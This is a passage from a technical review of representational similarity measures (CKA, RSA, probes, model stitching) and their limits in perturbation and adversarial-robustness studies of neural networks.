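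A score can also stay high despite harm. Two networks with identical hidden activity can compute different functions if their second layers differ. Changing only the second layer's weights therefore leaves CKA and RSA at the hidden layer at 1, however much the output changes.

How far the geometry of hidden activity can change without harm depends on the design of the study. After fine-tuning, it can change a lot, because later layers may have adapted to the new activity. When only the inputs change, or when a researcher edits activations directly, the next layer keeps its old weights, so its response stays the same only if those weights map the change in hidden activity to zero.

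### Easy features take up more room

Training also favours some features over others for reasons that have little to do with their importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

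The first two principal components separated inputs only by the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just those two, accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance while accuracy on the easy one stayed perfect. The hard feature needed at least four components.

Training order explains part of this. When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Some image classifiers showed the opposite bias, representing shape more strongly than colour although shape was harder to learn.

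The effect is large enough to make RSA scores misleading. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that each computed a different pair of features. Two networks that both computed a pair of hard features scored as less similar to each other under RSA than either did to a network that computed only easy features. The pattern was similar with Euclidean and cosine distances.

In a perturbation study, the same functional loss can therefore produce different scores. Erasing the easy feature would lower CKA sharply. Erasing the hard one might leave it almost unchanged, although the network outputs both features and its task requires both. Ranking two perturbations by CKA could thus reflect which features they affect rather than how much they damage the network's function.

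### How the choice of inputs can hide or create a difference

RSA and CKA compare only a network's responses to the inputs that the researcher chose. Suppose every photograph of a dog was taken outdoors and every photograph of a cat indoors. For two dogs and two cats, a unit that responds to the animal and a unit that responds to the background both give (1, 1, −1, −1). If a perturbation makes the layer switch from one to the other, CKA and RSA both stay at 1. If the set instead contains a dog outdoors, a dog indoors, a cat outdoors and a cat indoors, the animal unit gives (1, 1, −1, −1), the background unit gives (1, −1, 1, −1), and CKA is 0.

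Dujmović and colleagues raised this concern about RSA in 2023, and Lampinen and colleagues cite their work as a warning that systems computing different functions can look alike on a limited set of inputs. To solve the problem, the researcher has to vary the animal and the setting independently, because more photographs of outdoor dogs and indoor cats would leave the two confounded.

Symmetry in the inputs can instead make equivalent codes look different. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) give an example with four neurons that encode an angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred angle, less to angles nearby and not at all to angles 90 degrees or more away. The preferred angles are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can be shifted by any amount around the circle. A linear readout that adapts to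 the shift can recover the angle perfectly.

When four stimuli are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the neurons' preferred angles match them, each stimulus activates one neuron, and any two different stimuli have an inner product of 0. If the preferred angles lie halfway between the stimuli, each stimulus activates two neurons equally, and neighbouring stimuli have an inner product of 0.5. Standard CKA between the two codes is 2/√6, or 0.82. RSA is undefined because the first code puts all four stimuli equally far apart.

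The two codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all angles alike. The starting point matters if horizontal and vertical have a special meaning in the task. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also note that a finite set of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the difference between codes. In this example, two shifted codes have an RSA score of exactly 1 as long as neither puts all four stimuli equally far apart, even when their inner products differ considerably.

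### When geometry does track function

None of this makes geometry irrelevant to function. It means that the link holds under conditions, and some of them are known.

Braun and colleagues found that the training data completely determine the similarity matrix in their linear networks if a network solves its task with the smallest possible hidden activity and second-layer weights, or with the smallest possible weights in both layers. RSA then gives stable results that reflect the task. But these two kinds of solution have different similarity matrices, so comparing one with the other gives an imperfect score even when both networks compute the same function.

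They also asked what might push networks towards such solutions. Robustness to noise in the weights does, because large activity and large weights both amplify that noise, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't. The effect of weight noise could explain why trained networks often have similar geometry, and why training methods that keep weights small might encourage it. It is less reassuring after an ablation or a direct edit to the activations, since nothing then moves the network back to a minimal solution.

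A second condition is that noise is equal in all directions, which Schütt and colleagues require for reading an RDM as a summary of linear decoding.

A third approach is to measure only the geometry that the next layer uses. Multiplying both activation matrices by the next layer's weights before computing CKA removes directions that those weights map to zero. In the theorem's harmless case, where the shift is orthogonal to the weights, the score returns to 1. The multiplication also amplifies some small components, so it can reveal a loss that ordinary CKA misses. It is less useful when the next layer is wide, because a wide layer usually uses nearly every direction to some extent. It also doesn't account for information that other parts of the network use.

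Evidence is mixed on which measures best track function. In tests by Ding and colleagues, the Procrustes distance was the most consistent. Klabunde and colleagues later built ReSi, a larger benchmark covering image, language and graph networks. Two of its six tests measure whether similarity scores follow differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four compare networks that should differ in a known way, for example because some trained on random labels or learned a shortcut. No measure was best across all three kinds of network. Both sets of tests mostly compare separately trained networks, so a measure's rank is only indirect evidence of how well it detects damage to a single network.

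## Telling distortion from disruption

A CKA or RSA score of 0.7 between clean and perturbed activations shows that the relations among inputs have changed, but not whether the layer still holds the information it encoded before. In this section, we call the change a distortion if a fitted map of a stated kind, such as a linear map, can still recover that information from the perturbed activations, and a disruption if no map of that kind can.

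Distortion and disruption seem to have no established definitions as a pair, and researchers use both words loosely. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) uses "cascade disruption" for any divergence that an early change causes in later layers, whether or not information is lost. In *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024), the distortions are changes to the images themselves. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) comes closest to distinguishing the two. It describes earlier work in which added context rotates and scales the direction that encodes truth in a language model "rather than destroying it", so a probe fitted in the wrong context fails although the information remains.

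### What the definitions depend on

Whether a change counts as a distortion or a disruption depends on which maps are allowed to undo it. If only the identity map is allowed, every change is a disruption. If any function is allowed, a change is a disruption only when it makes different inputs indistinguishable. Most studies use linear maps, which lie between these extremes and resemble what the next layer can do in one step.

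Almudévar and Ortega (2026) formalize this dependence in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They define usable information as how much access to the activations reduces prediction error when the predictor must come from a stated class. To compare two representations, they fit the best map from one to the other and compute R², the share of the target's variance that the map predicts. Enlarging the class of maps can never lower this score. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, linear maps with an offset always scored at least as high as rotations with one overall scale, which always scored at least as high as rotations alone.

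R² also depends on which activations are predicted from which. Predicting the clean activations from the perturbed ones measures how much of the clean activity survived. Predicting in the other direction measures how much of the perturbed activity the clean activity explains, so R² is low when a perturbation adds noise, even if nothing is lost. Almudévar and Ortega use the lower of the two values as their similarity score, but only predicting the clean activations separates distortion from disruption.

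Whether a perturbation counts as distortion or disruption also depends on the inputs and on which information is being considered. Deleting a unit that responds only to faces has no visible effect when the inputs are photographs of landscapes. A perturbation could also erase the difference between roses and tulips but keep flowers distinct from fish. Almudévar and Ortega found this pattern when they compared layers on the 100 classes of an image dataset and then on its 20 broader categories. The layers were nearly always at least as similar on the broader task.

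### Two perturbations with nearly the same score

Suppose a layer has two units that respond to four inputs with (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), so they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One perturbation multiplies the first unit's responses by ten. Another sets the second unit's responses to zero.

Before the perturbation, both principal components have variance 1. Stretching changes the variances to 100 and 1, which gives a standard CKA of (100 + 1)/(√2 · √10,001), or 0.714. Deletion leaves variances of 1 and 0, which gives a CKA of 1/√2, or 0.707. Dividing the first unit's activations by ten undoes the stretch exactly, but nothing can undo the deletion, because inputs 1 and 2 now produce identical activations, and so do inputs 3 and 4.

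| Measure | First unit stretched tenfold | Second unit deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CKA | 0.714 | 0.707 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance, Pearson | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Participation ratio (clean value 2) | 1.02 | 1 |
| Total variance, relative to clean | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| R² of the map back, rotation only | −39.5 | 0.5 |
| R² of the map back, rotation and one overall scale | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| R² of the map back, any linear map | 1 | 0.5 |

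Total variance separates the two perturbations here only because one of them stretches a unit. Shrinking the second unit to a tenth gives the same CKA (0.714) and participation ratio (1.02) as stretching the first, but a relative variance of 0.505. All three values are close to those for deletion, even though multiplying the second unit by ten restores the clean activations. Of the measures in the table, only the unrestricted linear map separates all these cases.

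*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains why CKA cannot tell distortion from disruption. Linear CKA equals the average agreement between linear readouts of the two layers fitted to the same random targets, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The fit penalises large weights, so the readouts rely mainly on high-variance directions. If a layer has been stretched along its first unit, its readout therefore follows that unit and nearly ignores the second, much as it would if the second were gone. An ordinary regression, which has no weight penalty, could give the second unit more weight and use it fully.

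### Test 1: fit a map back to the clean activations

The most direct test fits a linear map from perturbed to clean activations and measures how well it works on new inputs:

1. Split the inputs into, say, five groups, keeping related inputs such as frames of one video together.
2. Fit the map on four groups by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Choose the strength of the penalty using those four groups only.
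3. Predict the clean activations of the fifth group, and repeat until each group has served once.
4. Compute R² as 1 minus the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the clean activations.

Testing on held-out inputs is essential because, with more units than training inputs, a linear map can normally reproduce the clean activations for those training inputs exactly, even from pure noise. On held-out inputs, noise gives an R² of about 0 or below.

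The R² ceiling is often below 1 even when nothing has changed. With 400 training photographs and 2,048 units, held-out photographs vary in directions not covered by the training set. If the activations varied equally in all directions, a map from the clean layer to itself would reach an R² of only about 0.2. Real activations usually do better because they vary mostly along a few directions. Running the same procedure from clean to clean therefore gives a baseline for the perturbed result. If R² is still rising as inputs are added, too little data may explain part of the gap.

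Recovery and similarity scores can differ widely. In the earlier noise example, debiased CKA fell to 0.20, but an ideal linear map would still recover the signal with an R² of 0.80. Estimating that map would take many more inputs than the 1,000 in the example.

R² is also sensitive to high-variance directions, though less so than CKA. In the earlier film-review example, R² would still be 0.999 after the small sentiment component was lost. Reporting R² separately for each principal component of the clean activations makes such a loss visible.

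### Test 2: compare a frozen probe with a refitted one

For a single label, a probe is more sensitive than a map fitted to recover the whole representation. A frozen probe is a linear classifier trained on clean activations and applied unchanged to perturbed ones. A refitted probe is trained on the perturbed activations. Both must be tested on inputs held out from training. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the label is still linearly decodable, but the direction that encodes it has changed. If both fail, the perturbation has disrupted the label, at least as far as a linear probe can detect.

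A drop in a frozen probe's score doesn't by itself show what caused it. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction that separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly in five language models, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random honest example above a random dishonest one) of at least 0.9997. On paraphrased questions, the same direction scored 0.52 to 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. The paper concludes that the direction is tied to the wording of the training questions. Paraphrasing could have produced the same scores by moving an honesty signal to another direction or by removing it. Refitting a probe on the paraphrases would help show which happened.

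A frozen probe that does worse than guessing is evidence that information remains. After a sign flip, for example, a frozen probe that was perfect before gets every binary label wrong, and reversing its answers makes it perfect again. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites two groups whose truth probes scored AUCs of about 0.37. If values that far below 0.5 hold up on more data, they suggest that the signal is reversed rather than missing.

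Researchers can also compare the directions themselves. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) recorded activations from four language models as they completed statements truthfully and falsely, with and without a passage of relevant text. They defined the truth vector as the difference between the activations for the true and the false completion. The truth vectors with and without the passage were nearly at right angles in early layers and closer in direction in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Adding the passage generally made the truth vector longer, which means the activations for true and false completions were further apart.

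In the middle layers, this looks like distortion because the direction moves but the separation between true and false completions remains. Length alone doesn't prove that the separation remains, because the spread within each group could grow as well. Probes usually had low accuracy in the early layers, so a right angle there may only mean that the layer did not yet encode truth clearly.

### Test 3: repeat the perturbation

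Applying the perturbation again with a new random seed shows whether it produces a consistent new arrangement or random scatter. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two perturbed recordings. If each is the clean geometry plus unrelated random changes, then

score(Y₁, Y₂) ≈ score(X, Y₁) × score(X, Y₂)

If perturbation only scatters the representations at random, the score between two perturbed runs should equal the product of their scores against the clean run. This follows from the definition of a cosine when the random parts of the two Gram matrices are uncorrelated with each other and with the clean matrix. The rule holds for debiased CKA and Pearson RSA, but not for standard CKA, because noise inflates the diagonals of both matrices. If each perturbed run scores 0.4 against the clean one, random scatter would give a score of 0.16 between the two. A score of 0.95 would mean that both runs moved to nearly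 the same new arrangement.

Repeats of a perturbation can agree even when information has been lost. Deleting a unit gives the same result every time, so the repeats score 1 with each other although the loss is permanent. Scatter between repeats isn't always a disruption either, because a linear map can often filter out the noise.

CKA also ignores rotations, so it can't distinguish two runs whose representations have the same geometry but lie along different directions. To detect this difference, the researcher can fit the map from test 1 on one run and apply it to the other. If the perturbation has no random component, as when a particular block is removed, the researcher can vary the runs by removing a different one of several similar blocks each time.

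### Test 4: check for collapse

Total variance and the participation ratio detect a layer that has lost most of its activity or most of its dimensions. As Harvey and colleagues note, the participation ratio ranges from 1, when a single direction holds all the variance, to the rank of the activation matrix, when all directions share it equally. A fall towards 1 suggests that the inputs now differ along only one direction, while a rise often indicates added noise.

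A fall in variance or participation ratio can signal lost information but doesn't prove it. Dividing every activation by a million removes nearly all the variance, but this can be reversed unless rounding or later noise swamps what is left. Stretching one unit lowered the participation ratio from 2 to 1.02 without losing any information. After a fall in either measure, the map from the perturbed activations back to the originals shows whether the shrunken directions are still readable.

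If the units of X and Y correspond, the participation ratio of the difference Y − X is also useful. It is low when all inputs move along a few directions and high when they move in many different directions. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) measured the dimensionality of this difference layer by layer for naturalistic image corruptions and adversarial inputs. The dimensionality grew with that of the clean representation, but the changes did not consistently fall along the dimensions that mattered for classification. The number of dimensions a perturbation affects is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

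### Test 5: find out which inputs changed

A moderate average similarity score can come from a moderate change to every input or a drastic change to a few. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, score each input separately by taking the cosine between its row in the clean network's Gram matrix and its row in the perturbed network's, after centering. They compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. CKA between such networks is above 0.9, but on average about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The networks disagreed most often on the low-scoring images, and at least one network was usually wrong on them.

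Low-scoring inputs also shared fewer nearest neighbours between the two networks, so nearest-neighbour overlap makes a good companion to the per-input cosine.

These scores show where relations between inputs changed, but they don't identify which input moved. In the earlier example, one unit's responses went from (−2, −1, 1, 2) to (−2, −1, 1, 6). Only input 4 moved, yet the per-input cosine is 0.92 for inputs 1, 2 and 4. The cosine is undefined for input 3, the only input whose nearest neighbour changed, because that input now lies at the mean. The difference Y − X shows which inputs moved, and the prediction errors of the map back show which inputs became hard to recover.

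### Reading the results together

In the table, "good" means close to the result of the same procedure on clean activations, and "poor" means close to the result with shuffled inputs. All the maps and probes are linear.

| Map back | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Other evidence | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Any CKA or RSA score | The information survives, and the old direction still works for this label |
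| Good | Poor | Good | Repeats agree | Distortion into a consistent new arrangement |
| Good | Poor | Good | Repeats disagree | Distortion that differs from run to run |
| Good | Poor | Poor | R² is low for some small components | Disruption of a feature with little variance |
| Poor | Either | Good | None needed | The label survives, but a linear map can't recover much of the rest |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Repeats agree, and variance or participation ratio falls | Disruption by deletion or collapse |
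| Poor | Poor | Poor | Repeats disagree, and participation ratio rises | Disruption by random scatter |
| Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | A few inputs have very low scores | A local change; rerun the tests with and without those inputs |

Real results often fall between these rows. For example, if a refitted probe's accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, the loss is partial, and the size of the drop is more informative than the label "distortion" or "disruption".

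### Why a distortion can still break behaviour

A distortion leaves the information recoverable, but the network may be unable to recover it, because later layers that keep the weights they learned on clean activity act like a frozen probe.

Suppose the layer in the stretch-and-deletion example feeds a unit that outputs "yes" when the first response plus twice the second is positive, and "no" otherwise. On clean activations the sums are 3, −1, 1 and −3, so the outputs are yes, no, yes, no, matching the sign of the second unit's response. Stretching the first unit changes the sums to 12, 8, −8 and −12 and the outputs to yes, yes, no, no, so half of them are wrong. Deleting the second unit instead gives sums of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the same outputs as the stretch. Although the outputs are the same in both cases, a refitted readout gets every answer right after the stretch and only half right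 after the deletion.

The size of a change doesn't show whether later layers can tolerate it. Labiosa and colleagues added typos to mathematics problems and measured how far the hidden states of language models moved. The final layer of Llama-3-8B moved about five times as far as that of Phi-3.5, yet Llama still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved without the typos, compared with only 60% to 72% for Phi.

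They also copied clean activations into the noisy run, one layer at a time, to see which layer would restore the correct answer. In the two models where this method was reliable, copying helped most at layers where the activations had moved least. The rank correlations between movement and recovery were −0.72 and −0.88, but neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers.

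Repairs also have to work with the layers they leave unchanged. When Labiosa and colleagues trained small add-on modules to correct the damage, modules in early layers disturbed the processing of clean inputs in every later layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a module covering layers 8 to 11 lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points.

### Can a refitted probe learn the task by itself?

A refitted probe is a trained model, so its success may reflect its own learning rather than what the layer encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. They propose control tasks to measure this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the probe can only memorise. A probe's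 selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained almost no accuracy but memorised far more, which is a good reason to start with linear probes.

Comparing clean with perturbed activations removes part of the problem, because both use the same type of probe, but a perturbation can still change how easily the probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang saw such a difference between two layers of one language model. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). A perturbation study should therefore report selectivity before and after the perturbation.

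A control task needs some feature that recurs between training and test inputs. If 500 photographs are all different, learning random labels for some of them doesn't help a probe predict the rest, so every probe scores at chance on the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a hidden state's position in a model's written reasoning as this feature. Its probes predict whether copying a state into another run will succeed, and copying succeeds more often for early positions. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes had positive selectivity, with means of 0.284 and 0.263 in two language models, so they detected more than position.

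Selectivity may also be low because the activations already encode the control task's labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe itself learned little. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answer to a random task. If a layer encodes which word it is processing, it also encodes any label that depends only on the word.

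### When a linear map fails

Information may still be present after a perturbation even when a linear map fails to recover it. Suppose two perturbed units respond (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) to four inputs, and the clean unit responds (1, −1, −1, 1) to the same inputs. The clean response is the product of the other two, so it can be recovered exactly, but the best linear map has an R² of 0.

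Networks with rectifiers can produce similar failures. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) divides the input space of such a network into regions according to which units are active. Within a region, the activations are a linear function of the input plus a constant. A single linear map can link the original activations to the transformed ones only if it satisfies the equations of all the visited regions, and there may be no such map even when each region has one that works.

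*Readout Representation* (2025) shows how much a non-linear method can recover. It altered the features of an image classifier, then searched for the image whose features best matched the altered ones. In the lower and middle layers, the features could move by a correlation distance of 0.7 while the recovered image stayed within 0.1 of the original. By this standard, even a large change was a distortion. The classifier's later layers don't do this search, so the result doesn't imply that they could still use the altered features.

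In practice, one can try several classes of map in order of flexibility, such as linear, quadratic, and a small network, each with its own ceiling and control. If all of them fail, one can conclude only that these maps, fitted on this many inputs, did not recover the information. Further training sometimes recovers information that probes missed, as when a model relearns something after unlearning.

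### Model stitching

Model stitching uses the network's own later layers to test recovery. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) joins the lower part of one network to the upper part of another through a small trainable layer and keeps everything else fixed. The stitching penalty is the increase in error over the intact network that supplied the upper part. In a perturbation study, the lower part comes from the perturbed network and the upper part from the clean one. In the stretch example, a stitch that divides the first unit by ten restores all four answers.

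Bansal and colleagues note that a stitch can discard activity the later layers don't need, so such activity affects CKA but not stitching. When they compared two networks trained in very different ways, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points.

The result depends on how the researcher trains the stitch. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes direct matching, which fits the stitch to the target layer's activations, from task loss matching, which trains it to produce the right outputs. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Balogh and Jelasity tested whether each method rates a layer as most similar to itself. Direct matching always did. Task loss matching did so for 64% of layers in one type of image classifier and 24% in another. Balogh and Jelasity attribute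 the failures to stitches that produce activations unlike any the upper layers normally receive but that still lead to the right outputs.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) made ten clusters of random vectors, one for each digit, and trained a stitch from these clusters into a network that recognises handwritten digits. The stitched network matched the original's accuracy, although no images were used. The vectors contained the class labels but not the shapes of the digits, so the stitch's success showed only that the labels could be recovered. A stitch trained on labels can likewise succeed after a perturbation that preserves only the labels.

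Direct matching, by contrast, may be too strict, according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), because it penalises errors in directions that don't affect the later layers. The paper proposes training the stitch to also reproduce the activations of the following layers, up to the one before the output.

In most perturbation studies, the map from test 1 can serve as the stitch. The researcher feeds its held-out predictions into the clean later layers and measures accuracy. A high R² with low accuracy means the map has missed something small that the network uses. If R² is low but accuracy recovers, what was lost didn't matter for this task. Bansal and colleagues also repeated the procedure from an untrained network, which shows how much accuracy the stitch can learn to produce on its own. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025)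 suggests the same control.

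## Studies that change the inputs: adversarial examples, counterfactual text and corrupted reasoning

When a study changes the inputs and leaves the weights alone, every difference between the clean and perturbed activations comes from the inputs. Interpreting the score still requires knowing how much the inputs changed and whether the network should respond to the change. Studies of adversarial images usually treat a high score as desirable, but one study of language models' written reasoning treats it as a sign that the reasoning no longer matters.

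### Adversarial images, layer by layer

Adversarial training defends a network by generating adversarial images during training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used CKA to compare each layer's activations for clean images with its activations for attacked versions of the same images, on CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. They computed CKA with the unbiased estimator, in batches of 1,024 images.

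| CIFAR-10 network | Test accuracy, clean | Test accuracy, attacked | CKA in early layers | CKA at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.9% | 0% | High | Near 0 |
| Adversarial training | 87.6% | 44.2% | High | High |

On the ImageNet subsets, CKA stayed high for up to the first third of the standard network. Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that adversarial images leave early layers largely unaffected, even in undefended networks.

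That conclusion is too strong because the weights are the same in both runs, so the small difference in the early layers causes the entire collapse later on. High CKA shows only that this difference is small compared with the variation among images. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, the attack has at most 1.6% as much energy as that variation, so clean and attacked images would already score close to 1 before entering the network. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size would show whether the early layers respond to it differently.

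### What a score near zero means in the last layer

An idealised classifier shows what information the final-layer score adds to the accuracy. Suppose its last layer has one unit for each of ten equally common classes, and only the predicted class's unit is active. Suppose also that it classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly.

An attack can reduce accuracy to 0% and leave CKA at 1. This happens if it turns all cats into dogs, all dogs into trucks and so on, with no two classes going to the same one, because the images stay in the same ten groups. If the attack instead sends each image to a random wrong class, accuracy is still 0% but standard CKA is 1/81, or about 0.01. A score near 0 therefore suggests that the attack scatters the images of one class over many wrong classes.

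For the adversarially trained network, the same calculation gives a CKA of (a − (1 − a)/9)² if a share a of the images keep their predicted class and the rest go to random other classes. The accuracies in the table imply that roughly 44% to 57% of predictions on test images could stay the same under the attack, which would give a CKA of 0.14 to 0.27. The high scores are possible because a real layer holds graded values, and an image's representation can cross a decision boundary without moving far. On test images, similarity can therefore be high even when the attack eliminates about half of the correct answers.

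Adversarial training also made distant layers of the same network much more similar to one another. A high score between clean and attacked activations is therefore less remarkable in such a network.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, located the damage with a different measure. For each layer, they placed clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. They counted an attacked image as overlapping its original if it was closer to the original than any clean image of another class was. In an undefended network with the same architecture as the one in the table, overlap was almost complete in the first layers. Under the same pixel limit, it was close to zero after the first block of the last group of layers, well before the output. In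 the last layer, attacked images formed clusters of mixed true classes, as in the scattering example.

This measure can also detect a shift shared by all attacked images, which CKA does not detect. But t-SNE distorts distances, and the study used only one trained network per architecture, so the exact layer where the drop occurs is uncertain.

### From similar activations to universal features

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, extended the CKA comparison to contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to related images. They compared contrastive learning, with and without class labels, to ordinary supervised learning. With standard training, activations for clean and attacked images differed substantially under all three methods, but after adversarial training they were very similar.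 The researchers interpreted this as convergence on a "universal set" of features that recur across models.

High similarity between clean and attacked activations within each network doesn't support the claim that features are universal across networks. One network could rely on shape and another on texture, and each could still respond to attacked images much as it does to clean ones. Testing for universal features requires comparing different networks with each other.

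*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) made that comparison and reported that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. It also identified a confound, which is that features often occur together in photographs. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives eyes and ears as an example. A network that detects eyes and one that detects ears can therefore produce similar activations for the same photographs.

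The proposed remedy is image inversion. An optimiser starts from an unrelated image and changes its pixels until one network's activations match those for a target photograph. The resulting image should contain the features this network uses, without others that merely accompany them. If a second network relies on different features, it won't respond to the inverted image as it does to the photograph.

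### Do robust networks really converge?

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the test with more measures, more datasets and a comparison of predictions. It covered up to seven architectures at up to five levels of robustness. At the layer before the classifier, it computed linear CKA, Procrustes similarity, overlap of the ten nearest neighbours, and a measure that compares the topology of the two sets of activations.

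| Comparison between networks | Trend as robustness rises |
|---|---|
| Activations, full ImageNet | Similarity rises, with broad agreement among measures |
| Activations, ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10 | No significant trend, except in neighbour overlap |
| Activations on inverted images, all three datasets | Similarity rises |
| Predictions on ordinary images | Agreement falls |
| Predictions on inverted images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | Agreement rises |

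The original CKA result therefore wasn't an artefact of CKA, but on ordinary images it depended on the dataset, and similar activations did not lead to similar predictions.

Part of the fall in agreement comes from lower accuracy, because networks that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. On ImageNet, for example, the accuracy of ResNet-50 dropped from 75.8% to 62.8% between the least and most robust versions. Klabunde and colleagues show that the networks could have agreed far more than they did at those accuracies, but acknowledge that agreement rose relative to the range that the accuracies allowed. The results contradict the claim that robust networks make nearly the same predictions, but they are weaker evidence that the networks' predictions diverge.

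They then checked whether the high average similarity hid a group of images that the networks represented differently. For the most robust ImageNet networks, they measured similarity separately on images where two networks agreed and images where the networks disagreed. The three global measures were higher on the images where the networks disagreed. Neighbour overlap was lower, but by less than one neighbour out of ten. A strict comparison would need groups of equal size, because standard CKA rises when there are fewer inputs. Even so, there is no sign that dissimilar activations caused the disagreements.

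The final classifiers were a better explanation for the disagreement. Klabunde and colleagues replaced each one with a new linear classifier trained on the network's fixed activations. The new classifiers were less accurate, but nearly all pairs of them agreed more than the original pairs had, including pairs from standard networks. One explanation in the paper is that the original classifiers had too little training time after the layers below them settled. But the new classifiers were also trained on ordinary rather than attacked images, which could have contributed to the higher agreement.

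Functional tests suggest that networks can have compatible representations even when the CKA between them is low. Cianfarani and colleagues found very low CKA between standard and adversarially trained networks. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, joined the lower layers of one kind to the upper layers of the other with a trained linear stitch. The joined networks were about as accurate as the originals on clean images, regardless of the layer at which they were joined.

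Robustness was harder to transfer, and stitching a robust network to a standard one generally did not produce a robust network, even when the stitch was trained on attacked images. The main exception was joining the lower layers of a robust network to the upper layers of a standard one near the output. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that late layers are easy to match because both networks have already grouped the images by class. Two networks can therefore be compatible for classifying clean images but not for resisting attacks, so no single similarity score could describe both relations.

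### Measuring shared invariances

A network is invariant to a change in the input if its activations stay the same. Two networks can respond similarly to photographs and still be invariant to different changes. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) proposes STIR (similarity through inverted representations), which measures how far one network shares another's invariances.

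1. Choose a reference network and a target network.
2. For each image, start from random pixels and optimise them until the reference network's activations nearly match those for the original.
3. Feed the original and optimised images to the target network and compute CKA between the two sets of activations.
4. Repeat with new samples and average the scores.

A high score means that the target network also represents the optimised images much like the originals. A worst-case version searches for images that the reference network represents the same way but the target network represents very differently.

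Nanda and colleagues tested pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Pair of networks | CKA on ordinary images | STIR, both directions | Worst-case STIR, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 0.054 and 0.070 |

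CKA is slightly higher for the two standard networks than for the two adversarially trained ones, but STIR is far lower. Predictions on the optimised images support STIR, because the two standard networks made the same prediction on only 35% to 52% of them, compared with about 90% for the adversarially trained pair.

STIR is directional because one network can share all of another's invariances without the reverse being true. For example, a network with constant output shares every invariance of any other network, but the other network usually doesn't share all of its invariances. STIR is undefined in this case, though, because CKA becomes 0/0. The low worst-case scores show that even the adversarially trained networks differ on some images. Their training covered only small changes to real photographs, whereas the optimised images started from random pixels and can look nothing like the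 originals.

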